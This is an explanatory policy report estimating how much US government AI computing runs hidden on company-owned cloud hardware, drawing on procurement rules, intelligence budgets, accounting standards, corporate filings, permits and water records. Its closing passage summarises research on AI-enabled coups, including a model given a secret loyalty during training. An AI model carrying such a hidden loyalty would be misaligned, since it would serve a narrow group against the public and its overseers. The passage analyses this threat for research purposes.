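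After signing a contract, the officer normally files a report in the Federal Procurement Data System. The database covers "all unclassified contract actions" above a small threshold, according to GSA's *FPDS Modernization Happening on July 25, 2025* (2025). The Federal Acquisition Regulation excludes actions whose required data "would constitute classified information." Those data include the buyer, the seller and the price, so if the agency's purchase from Amazon is itself classified, the database has no entry for it. A 2011 Federal Register notice confirmed that agencies need not report classified contract actions.

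The exemption depends on what the report would reveal, so secret work is not automatically exempt. Orders under JWCC can therefore appear in the database even when they are for Secret or Top Secret services. The Defense Department withholds new entries from the public for 90 days to reduce the risk to military operations. In rare cases, an officer may also hide who won the contract by entering a generic code in place of the vendor's own. If an agency buys its computing through a defense contractor, the entry will name the contractor and may not mention Amazon.

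Some deals are missing from contract reports for reasons unrelated to secrecy. *Subpart 4.6* of the acquisition regulation excludes real estate leases from its definition of a contract action. If the Army accepts part of the computing capacity at Fort Bliss as rent, a researcher who adds up contract reports could miss thousands of unclassified accelerators. The definition also excludes "other transactions," flexible agreements that the Defense Department often uses to develop new technology. The department reports many of these under a separate heading, so a search limited to contracts would miss them.

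The rules for such a search are likely to change. GSA closed the database's old search page on February 24, 2026, and moved the function to another government website, according to GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*. The government is also rewriting the acquisition regulation and published proposed rules in June 2026, according to Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments*. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 4 Crosswalk* shows subpart 4.6 as empty in the new layout.

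### Two totals for intelligence spending

The $70 million would come from the intelligence budget, which has two parts. The National Intelligence Program pays for all of the CIA and for the strategic work of agencies such as the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that meets the Defense Department's own needs. Its money may also add capacity to national systems, so both programs could help pay for the same accelerators.

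A 2007 law requires the director of national intelligence to publish the National Intelligence Program's total within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year. For fiscal 2025, Congress provided $73.3 billion for that program and $27.8 billion for the Military Intelligence Program, according to *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a table from the director's office. The table rounds to the nearest $100 million, which is more than the entire imaginary order.

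Much larger changes are just as hard to interpret. The Military Intelligence Program received $30.9 billion for fiscal 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The Department of War requested $50.0 billion for fiscal 2027, 62 percent more, in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. AI computing could account for much of that increase or almost none of it, since the department might equally want the money for satellites or drones.

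The defense budget is little help, because some intelligence money passes through ordinary military accounts. In November 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told the military departments to pass on shares of their funding to national intelligence agencies (*FY2026 Department of War Apportionment*, 2025). Adding the national intelligence total to the full defense budget would therefore count some dollars twice.

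The agencies still have to explain their spending to Congress. Its intelligence committees receive the details in classified form, so they could ask how many accelerators the $70 million bought. The public gets only the totals and any unclassified appropriations, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026).

### Altered financial statements

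Federal agencies also publish yearly financial statements. In October 2018 the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which writes federal accounting rules, issued SFFAS 56, a standard on classified activities. The Defense Department was undergoing its first full audit that year. The department and others had warned that a rigorous audit could expose secret programs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Financial Accounts May Be “Modified” to Shield Classified Programs*.

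FASAB's *SFFAS 56* (2020) tells agencies to modify their public statements where necessary "to prevent the disclosure of classified information." Under the basic version of this rule, the modifications must not change an agency's net results (its revenue minus its costs) or its net position (its assets minus its debts). The agency in the example could report the $70 million under building maintenance instead of computing services, which would leave both figures the same.

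An agency may also move one of its components from its own statement to another agency's. If the first agency spent $500 million and the second $300 million, moving a $70 million component would change the published figures to $430 million and $370 million. Both agencies' figures would be wrong, although the combined total would still be right. Some critics considered this provision the most important part of the standard, according to Government Executive's *Accounting Board Sides with Secrecy Hawks on Classified Defense Spending* (2018).

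FASAB can allow further changes through formal interpretations, and it issued a classified one in March 2019. *Notice of Issuance of Interpretation of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 8* (2019) gives only the interpretation's title and how to apply for access, so the public can't know everything the standard permits.

National security agencies supported SFFAS 56 as a sensible precaution, while some accountants and government watchdogs opposed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* objected that agencies could misstate spending on particular items without acknowledging it. The standard still requires agencies to keep accurate accounts separately, so that auditors with security clearances can check them.

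SFFAS 56 probably matters less for estimates of computing capacity than its critics imply. Even a completely honest financial statement would put the $70 million in a broad category of spending, and it would not list the 2,000 accelerators as agency property because Amazon owns them.

### Amazon's published accounts

Amazon would record the order in its own books, but investors would not see it. US accounting rules require a company to divide its reported results the way its top managers divide the business. Amazon reports three segments, North America, International and AWS, and groups government customers with all other AWS customers. AWS had sales of about $108 billion in 2024, so the order would be less than 0.1 percent of the segment's sales.

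Microsoft, Google and Oracle also combine government and commercial cloud revenue. Palantir runs its government and commercial businesses as separate segments and publishes revenue for each. Amazon could do the same without naming any agency, but the rules don't require it.

The rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10 percent of its revenue, and they treat the whole federal government as one customer. Amazon's total revenue was about $638 billion in 2024, so it could have sold the government almost $64 billion that year, about seven times the JWCC ceiling, without having to disclose it. A small company that sold mainly to the Pentagon would exceed the 10 percent threshold.

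Reserved capacity is also hard to identify from capital spending. At the $81,000 per chip that MITRE paid for its cluster, 2,000 accelerators would cost Amazon about $162 million. Amazon spent about $83 billion on property and equipment in 2024, including warehouses, and did not publish a figure for classified regions.

Amazon also reports its backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts. The backlog includes only contracts with an original term of more than one year, which would narrowly exclude the imaginary order. A three-year reservation would be included, but in the same total as commitments from banks and AI developers. A metered order that the agency can cancel without penalty adds little firm backlog, even if its ceiling is high.

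### The national security exemption for company books

US securities law makes an exception for some secret government business. Section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to keep accurate books and maintain adequate controls over their transactions. Paragraph (3), which Congress added in the *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977*, exempts certain people who cooperate with a national security agency from any "duty or liability" under those requirements.

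The exemption applies only if the head of the agency issues a "specific, written directive" under presidential authority and sets out the facts that justify it. Each directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it in writing. Every October the agency head must send the House and Senate intelligence committees a summary of what the directives covered. In 2006 President George W. Bush authorized the director of national intelligence to issue these directives.

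The SEC Historical Society's *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977) contains an early draft that applied only where following the rules would probably disclose classified information. In the final law, Congress replaced that condition with the broader phrase "matters concerning the national security."

The exemption covers only bookkeeping and internal controls. A company must still file annual reports and must not deceive investors, because those duties come from other parts of securities law. A company that kept false books under a directive could still face legal trouble if those books made its published accounts misleading.

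Amazon would have little need for a directive to handle the hypothetical $70 million order, because it could record the amount accurately, let cleared auditors inspect the contract and include the money in AWS revenue. A directive would be more useful if an agency wanted to keep the company's own staff from recognizing a payment. No directive to a cloud company is publicly known, but the law does not require anyone to publish such directives.

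### Lists of government AI uses

In December 2020 President Trump ordered federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The order excludes AI in defense and national security systems, so the Top Secret accelerators would not appear in the inventories.

Agency inventories of AI uses do not help much with measuring computing capacity, because they describe tasks, such as summarizing documents or detecting fraud, and rarely indicate how much hardware an agency uses for them. A tool that answers a few questions a day and one that runs on thousands of chips can each get a single entry.

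### Buildings, power and cooling

The accelerators still need a building, electricity and cooling, all of which can leave records outside the intelligence agencies. Companies also reveal some details to attract customers. AWS's *Top Secret Cloud* lists multiple availability zones but gives no number of machines. The Washington Times (2025) reported that when Amazon announced its second Secret region, the Army's chief information officer publicly welcomed it as a backup site. This identified the Army as a likely user, but not how much capacity it would use.

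Air permits often reveal more about a data center's size. Nearly all data centers have diesel generators for power failures, and these often need a state permit. Virginia's environmental agency, DEQ, publishes a list of permits by company and county. An Amazon subsidiary's application to install 72 generators at a large commercial campus in Fairfax County confirmed that Amazon would be the occupant, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Amazon named as end customer for Starwood data centers in Herndon, Virginia*.

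A site's backup generators give a rough upper limit on its power use, because the owner wants enough of them to keep everything running. But some are spares, and part of the power goes to cooling. A permit also doesn't show whether the building contains accelerators, ordinary processors or disks.

Grid connection requests and land purchases can reveal a project before construction begins, but companies often make them through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. Meta has used one called Wildcat LLC, according to *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Cleanview also notes that planned data centers have no downloadable public queue like those for power plants. A job advertisement for a data center technician with a Top Secret clearance suggests classified work nearby, although it could be for several sites or for replacing one person who left.

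Satellite images help researchers follow data center construction and estimate power use. According to TechSpot's *New map reveals true scale*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, looks for cooling equipment on roofs and around buildings. More cooling usually means more heat, and therefore more electricity. But a photograph can't show whether a government or a commercial customer is using the machines inside.

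### How reporters found the Warrenton data centers

Local records can disclose a lot, as one widely reported case shows. The Warrenton Training Center, a classified government communications complex in Fauquier County, Virginia, has served the CIA and the NSA. In 2015 the local news site Fauquier Now reported that Vadata, an Amazon subsidiary, planned to build a $200 million data center there.

Vadata had applied for local tax breaks worth $2.7 million. Officials had blacked out much of the application, which called the project "Project Sunrise," according to DatacenterDynamics' *Amazon to build data center on a classified US intelligence campus*. The legible parts showed that the company had already invested $26.4 million at the complex and expected the new building to employ 51 people. *Amazon Plans Virginia Data Center to Serve Federal Clients* (Sverdlik, 2015) reported that, as far as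 a county official knew, the federal government would be the only customer. If he was right, the building was dedicated capacity.

Fauquier Now later found plans for another data center at the complex in a 100-page environmental assessment at the town's public library. DatacenterDynamics' *Impact assessment reveals new US intelligence data center* reported that the plan included about 27 data processing containers and up to 15 three-megawatt generators. The assessment described how the builders would avoid disturbing a species of bat, but it did not give a price or name the company that would run the site.

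The 15 large generators could supply 45 megawatts, enough for at most 22,500 modern accelerators at 500 per megawatt. Adding that number to a total for military AI would be a mistake, because the government planned the site for completion in 2020, before the AI boom, and much of its equipment may have been for storage or ordinary computing. The documents are good evidence that dedicated capacity was coming to Warrenton, but they contain very little information about accelerators.

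They would also not help find the hypothetical order if Amazon already had room for 2,000 accelerators in a classified building. The company could install them without new walls, generators or a larger grid connection, so nothing outside would change.

### The water dispute in Utah

The NSA opposed the release of water records for its data center in Bluffdale, Utah, which buys cooling water from the city. When the *Salt Lake Tribune* requested the records, the agency argued that releasing them was dangerous because "one could ultimately determine the computing power and capabilities" of the center, as quoted in Techdirt's *Utah State Records Committee Orders City Of Bluffdale To Reveal Data* (2014).

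Water use can indicate a facility's computing power, up to a point, because evaporating water carries heat away, nearly all of a computer's electricity turns into heat, and electricity use is a rough guide to computing power. Bluffdale charged the NSA a flat $2.05 per 1,000 gallons, according to Gizmodo's *The NSA Has Been Ordered to Disclose How Much Water It*, so even a water bill would have been enough to start the calculation.

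But the NSA had already published a better number, the center's power requirement of 65 megawatts, while keeping its data storage capacity secret (WYSU, 2013). The center also needed 1.5 million gallons of cooling water a day, according to the same report. Evaporating a gallon removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so evaporating all that water would remove the heat from roughly 160 megawatts, two and a half times the published figure. Some of the water probably drains away to flush out minerals, and the 1.5 million gallons may be a maximum for hot days. An analyst who had only the water figure could have badly overestimated the center's power demand.

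In 2014 Utah's State Records Committee voted 5–0 for the newspaper. DatacenterDynamics' *Committee orders Bluffdale to release NSA data center water records* reported that members dismissed the security argument at the hearing. The power figure was already public, so they had good reason to doubt that the water records would do much more harm.

Similar disputes arise over commercial data centers, without any claim of national security. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Judges in Denver and El Paso County order disclosure of data centers’* reports that utilities argued that water records would reveal customers' bills, but judges ordered the records released. Utah passed a law in 2026 that makes large new data centers report their water use. The Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting* explains that if disclosure would help competitors, a business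 can ask the state to withhold everything except the amount of water withdrawn. The law exempts data centers that were already operating or under construction, so it would not produce new figures for the NSA's site.

### The case for withholding capacity figures

Detailed figures could help an enemy. A rival that knew how many accelerators the NSA had could estimate how many intercepted calls the agency could translate, and then send more traffic than it could handle. A sudden rise in use might warn of a coming operation. Figures for each site would also show which buildings to attack first. An official may reasonably withhold a fact that looks harmless on its own, because an enemy could combine it with others.

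These dangers are greatest for recent figures about individual sites. Nobody could tell from a national total for the previous year, rounded to the nearest 10,000 accelerators, which agency was busy or where its machines were. The intelligence budget is a precedent. The government kept its total secret throughout the Cold War but has published it every year since 2007. The Defense Department says that releasing the military intelligence program's total doesn't endanger any classified activity.

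Publishing a capacity total would be somewhat riskier than publishing a budget total, because it measures something an enemy would have to defeat. Several years of totals would show how quickly the United States was expanding, and an unexpectedly low number could expose a weakness. But China has satellites and spies, and probably knows more about American classified data centers than the American public does. Publishing an old, rounded total would probably do little additional harm, although officials with access to secret assessments of China's knowledge can judge this better than outsiders.

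Relaxing secrecy would solve only part of the problem. If the agency declassified the imaginary order, the contract database might show a $70 million purchase of cloud services from Amazon, but not the number of accelerators. Amazon's accounts would not change. Amazon could publish its total government revenue without revealing much about any particular agency, but researchers would still need to know how much of that money paid for accelerators rather than storage, software and support.

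## Estimating how much private capacity serves the state

Researchers who count the world's AI hardware usually sort it by owner, so they list a classified cloud region as Amazon's or Microsoft's even if only the government can use it. Public data on power, prices and chip sales still allow rough estimates of how much company-owned hardware serves the state. In the United States the share is probably below 1 percent today, and Amazon's planned expansion of its government capacity could raise it by a few percentage points at most.

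### How datasets label government-only machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has the best-known figures on ownership. It covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, found through company announcements, the TOP500 list and other public sources. To be included, a system needed at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when it first ran. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the systems they found hold 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

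The study called a system private if a company owned it and public if a government or university did. A mixed system had owners of both kinds, or was a private project that got more than 25 percent of its funding from a government. The private share of computing power rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent.

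Public capacity grew during those years, but private capacity grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private ones by a factor of 2.7. Over six years, those rates multiply public capacity by 34 and private capacity by almost 390.

Governments tend to be more open than companies about their supercomputers, so the true public share may be lower than 15 percent, though secret government machines would raise it. Pilz and colleagues also point out that public bodies can use private machines through the cloud, but ownership labels don't show how often they do.

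Under these rules, Amazon's Top Secret regions would count as private, because Amazon pays for the hardware and recovers the cost through its charges. Australia's planned Top Secret cloud might count as mixed, because the government has committed at least A$2 billion in advance. Any difference in labels would come from how the customer pays, since the two clouds will do much the same job.

Epoch AI now maintains this collection, which has 482 clusters. It defines a cluster's owner as whoever owns the hardware and notes that someone else may rent it long term. A separate field lists known users, which can include the US government. But Epoch AI has filled in that field for only 59 percent of the clusters and doesn't divide a cluster's time among its users. A researcher could use the collection to find private clusters with government customers, but not to calculate the government's share.

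Epoch AI also studies individual data centers, using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its list of 96 sites gives the owner of the chips and the AI companies that use them, but doesn't sort sites into public and private (Epoch AI). The entry for the Colossus 1 data center lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. Only AI labs count as users, so the NSA wouldn't count as one if it rented the same building.

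Classified sites are also easy to miss. Epoch AI concentrates on large data centers that opened in 2024 or later and says it may be missing many data centers smaller than 100 megawatts. It judges size from visible cooling equipment, which is harder to do for standard AWS buildings because they have no obvious outdoor fans. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent.

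Chip sales give a more complete total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips manufacturers have sold and divides them among buyers. It credits rented computing to the cloud company and assigns all of Amazon's own Trainium chips to Amazon (Epoch AI, 2026), so Amazon's share probably already includes accelerators in a classified region. Epoch AI counts US national laboratories under "Other" and uses "China" to mean companies based there, not the Chinese government.

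| Dataset | What the researchers record | How they would record Amazon's classified regions |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Private, public or mixed ownership | As private, if they found them |
| Epoch AI's clusters | Owner, sector and known users | As private, perhaps with the US government as a user |
| Epoch AI's data centers | Chip owner and AI labs using the site | As Amazon's, if they found them |
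| Epoch AI's chip owners | Each large company's total | Within Amazon's total |
| Epoch AI's chip users | Five AI developers | Not at all |

Epoch AI introduced its AI Chip Users explorer in September 2026 because the owners and users of AI chips differ so much (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very few of the chips they use. The explorer's method could also estimate governments' chip use if they published their power capacity, as OpenAI has.

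The same problem arises outside the United States. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that non-U.S. governments support to further their national interests. These projects accounted for about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them.

### Formulas for the state's share

A better count would divide a country's AI capacity by who decides its use. It needs five quantities, all in the same unit and for the same date:

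- **T** is the country's total AI capacity, whoever owns it.
- **D** is dedicated capacity on company-owned hardware.
- **R** is reserved capacity outside D.
- **M** is metered use outside D and R, averaged over a year.
- **C** is callable capacity that isn't already in D, R or M.

The reserved share is (D + R) / T. It includes idle machines. The directed share adds what the government is using by the hour:

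(D + R + M) / T

An upper bound adds everything the government could claim:

(D + R + M + C) / T

Suppose a country has 1,000 units of capacity. Of these, 40 are in classified regions, the government has reserved another 10, and it uses an average of 20 more by the hour. It can also claim 330 units by contract in an emergency, but these include the 30 it already reserves or uses outside the classified regions, so C is 300. The reserved share is 5 percent, the directed share is 7 percent, and the upper bound is 37 percent. Adding all 330 units would count 30 of them twice and give 40 percent.

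Double counting is also easy inside a classified region. If an agency reserves ten accelerators there, R doesn't change, because D already includes them. D also already includes the machines used for a Secret order that an agency pays for by the hour under JWCC, so M should include only the agency's use of ordinary commercial machines.

These formulas cover only company-owned machines. If the government in the example also owns 50 of the 1,000 units, it directs 120 units altogether, or 12 percent.

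The upper bound isn't very informative for the United States. It would be close to 100 percent, because almost any commercial accelerator there could be subject to a rated order. A narrower bound that counts only the capacity companies have promised by contract would be more useful, but no such contract is public.

### From Amazon's planned power to chips

The largest public figure for government cloud capacity is the 1.3 gigawatts Amazon plans to add. Converting it to chips requires a standard unit, because a new accelerator can do the work of several old ones. Researchers often use the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. This compares only peak speeds, and actual performance also depends on memory and networking.

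At 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 1.3 gigawatts would support about 930,000 H100-equivalents. The 1.4-kilowatt figure is sensible for the H100 itself. In March 2025, the Colossus data center had 200,000 H100s and similar chips and needed about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Newer chips use more electricity but do much more computing per watt. The largest sites on Epoch AI's list in late 2026 give more current values.

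| Site | Chip owner | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | What 1.3 gigawatts would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 | 1.03 million |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 | 1.53 million |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 | 1.57 million |
| Stargate, Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 | 1.61 million |

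The power and capacity figures come from Epoch AI, and the efficiency figures are the ratio of the two. Amazon's site, which Anthropic uses and which contains largely Trainium2 chips, is the least efficient of the four by this measure. The government expansion will use both Trainium and Nvidia chips, so its efficiency could fall anywhere in the range these four sites span.

It's also unclear whether Amazon's figure of 1.3 gigawatts includes cooling and other overhead. If it does, less power is left for computers. Epoch AI assumes that total power at a large cloud company's site is 1.2 times the power for computing equipment, which would lower the range to between 850,000 and 1.34 million H100-equivalents. Allowing for both readings of Amazon's figure, the plan would support roughly 850,000 to 1.6 million.

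Amazon's announced spending somewhat supports the higher figures. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction and land. At that rate, 1.3 gigawatts would cost $49 billion, close to the $50 billion maximum that Amazon announced. This suggests that the 1.3 gigawatts excludes cooling and that Amazon has budgeted for many accelerators. The match could be a coincidence, though, because secure buildings cost more than ordinary ones.

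Only part of this would be AI computing for classified work. Amazon describes the expansion as "AI and supercomputing capacity" and lists drug discovery, energy research, supply chains, defense and intelligence among its uses. Amazon says it already serves more than 11,000 government agencies, and most of them can't be military or intelligence agencies.

Any correction is partly guesswork because the division of power between regions is unpublished. If between a quarter and three quarters of the power went to the Secret and Top Secret regions, and AI accelerators used 60 to 90 percent of that share, the expansion would add between 130,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents of dedicated AI capacity, none of which is known to exist yet.

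Installing the servers later would raise their total computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues found that computing per watt in leading AI supercomputers grows by a factor of 1.34 each year. If that continues, a server that Amazon installs two years from now will do about 1.8 times as much computing as one installed today, using the same electricity.

### From spending to chips

Spending gives an estimate of how much private computing capacity the government uses now. Suppose defense and intelligence agencies spend $1 billion a year on commercial cloud services. At $4 per accelerator per hour, they could rent about 28,500 accelerators all year. If only a tenth of the money goes to accelerators, the number falls to about 2,850.

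Neither the $1 billion nor the tenth comes from a published record. JWCC is the only large part of this spending with usable public figures, and the Defense Department has committed an average of roughly $300 million to $360 million a year under it since the first orders in March 2023. The $1 billion therefore assumes that CIA, NSA and other contracts add about twice that amount. Given the size of the intelligence contracts, the total could easily be too low.

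The hourly price is easier to check. AWS charges $5.97 per hour for an H100 reserved and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists prices elsewhere from $1.38 on small clouds to $12.29 for on-demand rental from the largest companies.

Big customers pay much less than the list price. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its capacity grew that year from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. If growth was a steady percentage rate, capacity averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI paid about $2 per hour for each.

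| Price per hour | Source of the price | $1 billion a year, all on accelerators | A tenth on accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Implied by OpenAI's 2025 bill | 57,000 | 5,700 |
| $4.00 | Starting assumption | 28,500 | 2,850 |
| $5.97 | AWS, reserved and prepaid | 19,100 | 1,910 |
| $12.29 | Highest on-demand price | 9,300 | 930 |

The AWS price is probably the best guide to what an agency would pay for unclassified work, since the Defense Department has no commitment as large as OpenAI's to bargain with. JWCC caps prices at the vendor's commercial rates, but Top Secret services have no commercial equivalent and may well cost more.

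Prices have also been rising. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median on-demand price for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The chips in that group changed over the period, so the increase isn't for any one chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from earlier in 2026, reported a 40 percent rise for H100s alone. When AI companies are short of accelerators, prices rise and an agency with a fixed budget gets fewer of them, so a larger cloud bill doesn't necessarily mean more computing.

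The estimate depends as much on the share of spending that goes to accelerators as on the price of renting them. If the share were half instead of a tenth, the $1 billion would rent between 4,600 and 28,500 accelerators. A tenth seems reasonable for agencies whose cloud contracts began as replacements for ordinary data centers, but the share has presumably been growing since those agencies started using large AI models.

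These numbers can't go into the formula as M without adjustment. About half of the potential value of JWCC orders was for unclassified work, according to the official breakdown in 2025. If the same is true of the $1 billion, then at the AWS price only about 950 of the 1,910 accelerators are outside the classified regions, and the rest are already part of D.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The power estimate of 930,000 is more than 300 times the spending estimate of 2,850. Better values for power and price don't close the gap. Both estimates could be right, because the power estimate covers what Amazon may build, while the spending estimate covers what agencies use.

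Most of the difference comes from timing. Amazon's expansion adds nothing to D until Amazon installs the machines. The spending estimate covers present use but leaves out installed accelerators that no agency is renting. These could be a large part of the total in a classified region with a lot of spare hardware.

The two estimates also cover different customers. Much of Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts may serve civilian agencies and private companies on GovCloud, whereas the $1 billion covers only defense and intelligence. Non-AI hardware also affects the two estimates in opposite ways. Treating all 1.3 gigawatts as accelerators makes the first estimate too high. The second depends almost entirely on how much of the bill goes to storage and ordinary servers.

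Even after these corrections, Amazon seems to be planning for much more government demand than exists today. If it spends the full $50 billion, with two thirds going to equipment that lasts five years and the rest to buildings that last 20, it would need about $7.5 billion a year to recover its investment, before paying for electricity or staff. That is more than seven times the $1 billion in the spending estimate and over 20 times average annual JWCC commitments.

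Amazon may have reason to expect such growth. Agencies could move from testing AI models to using them for most of their analysis, and some of the money could come from civilian agencies and contractors. But Amazon can build less if the orders don't come, so the full 1.3 gigawatts is better treated as the top of a range than as a forecast.

### Comparison with the whole industry

Manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. *AI chips*, a November 2026 page from Epoch AI, found that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. That growth would bring the total to about 52 million by the end of 2026. If it takes three months to install a chip, about 40 million of those would be running.

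The data center list gives a similar estimate. Its 96 sites have 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, which would support 12 to 19 million H100-equivalents at the efficiencies in the table above. If that capacity is 46 percent of the world total, the total is 26 to 41 million. The real range is wider because Epoch AI is uncertain about the list's coverage.

About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If the world total is 40 million H100-equivalents, the US total, T, is about 29 million.

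| Capacity | H100-equivalents | Share of US total in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending estimate, a tenth of $1 billion | 930 to 5,700 | 0.003% to 0.02% |
| Amazon's planned government expansion, classified AI only | 130,000 to 1.1 million | 0.4% to 3.8% |
| Amazon's planned government expansion, everything | 850,000 to 1.6 million | 3% to 6% |
| Amazon's New Carlisle site | 818,000 | 2.8% |

Amazon's government expansion would have only about 25 percent more power than the campus it has built for Anthropic in Indiana. It would be smaller than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which used 1.9 gigawatts. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google AI chips equal to about 2 million H100s.

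The largest cloud companies own far more AI computing capacity than any government customer. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024 (Epoch AI).

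The industry's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The $50 billion that Amazon may spend on government capacity over several years equals about 5 percent of one year's total. AWS alone had planned to spend more than $100 billion in 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues.

The government's share will look even smaller by the time Amazon finishes its expansion. If US capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year for two more years, it would reach almost 200 million H100-equivalents. Even with chips that are 1.8 times as efficient, the entire expansion would be only about 0.8 to 1.5 percent of that total. The share would be larger if growth slowed before then, which could happen because the industry may not be able to keep raising its spending so quickly.

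A small share can still be a lot of computing. Even 130,000 H100-equivalents would have about nine times the capacity of Frontier, which Pilz and colleagues ranked as the world's leading AI supercomputer in 2023.

### Moving one site from private to public

A single large site can greatly change a country's figures because the datasets are incomplete. As of March 2025, Pilz and colleagues had found 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States. Suppose that 80 percent were private, 15 percent public and 5 percent mixed, as in their worldwide figures. If the government also had exclusive use of a private site with 200,000, the size of Colossus at the time, that site would give it more capacity than the entire public share of 127,500.

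| How researchers count the site | Private | Public or state-directed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By owner | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| By use, within the sample | 56.5% | 38.5% | 5% |
| By use, if the sample covers 15% of the real total | 76.5% | 18.5% | 5% |

Within the sample, the state's share more than doubles, although nobody has bought or moved a chip. But if the sample covers only 15 percent of the country's capacity, the same site changes the national shares by just 3.5 percentage points. A researcher who finds one secret government customer and measures the change only within the sample would greatly exaggerate its importance.

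Researchers could disagree by about this much over Solstice, the supercomputer planned at Argonne. Each of its 100,000 Blackwell chips would be roughly equal to two H100s in computing power, and researchers could classify the machine as public because of its site or private because of its owner. If the government provided more than 25 percent of the funding, it would be classified as mixed.

The effect is stronger in countries with less capacity. Pilz and colleagues found only 110,000 H100-equivalents in China, so reclassifying a site of 20,000 from private to state-directed would change the shares by 18 percentage points. Outsiders would have trouble checking the reclassification, because Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to protect its sources.

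### The number that matters most

Knowing how many accelerators are already in the classified regions of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle would improve the estimate most. They make up most of D, which has the widest range of plausible values in the formula. The estimates for T in this section differ by a factor of about two. M is probably only a few thousand accelerators, so even a large error in M would hardly affect the directed share. R may be close to zero, since publicly known contracts reserve so little capacity.

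For D to reach 1 percent of the US total, the companies would need about 290,000 H100-equivalents in classified regions. Epoch AI's figure for servers and networks is $26 billion per gigawatt, or around $26,000 per H100-equivalent if each uses about one kilowatt. The hardware would therefore cost about $7.5 billion. Spread over five years, that is $1.5 billion a year, more than the whole cloud budget in the spending estimate.

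The intelligence agencies could be spending that much in secret. But a total between a few thousand and 100,000 H100-equivalents, at most about 0.3 percent of US capacity, seems more likely because new accelerators have been slow to reach Amazon's Secret region.

The division of Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts between GovCloud and the classified regions will matter just as much for future estimates. Amazon could publish that division without naming a site or a customer. If it also published the share of power going to accelerators, the estimate for its classified AI capacity would narrow from its current range of 130,000 to 1.1 million. Most of the remaining uncertainty would be about which chips it installs and when.

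## Whether hidden state capacity is a warning sign of concentrated power

Some researchers worry that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, or escape the usual limits on power it already has. Such a group would be harder to stop if nobody else knew about its computing capacity. The danger is plausible, but hidden capacity is weak evidence of it, because almost any government with an intelligence service hides some. Hiding capacity from the government's own legislature would be much more alarming.

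### How AI could replace people who might refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) gives the best-known version of the argument. A ruler who wants to break the law normally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, analysts to find opponents, and officials to keep paying everyone. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a reporter. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, various military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. A ruler with AI that could do these jobs would need far fewer people to agree.

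Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways AI could serve a few people. Leaders could build an AI workforce that obeys them personally. Someone with access to the training process could give a model a secret loyalty. Or a small group could have the only access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. Hidden capacity matters most for the third, because courts, legislators and rival politicians can't investigate computers they don't know exist.

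Parts of such a plot would take a great deal of computing, but others would take almost none.

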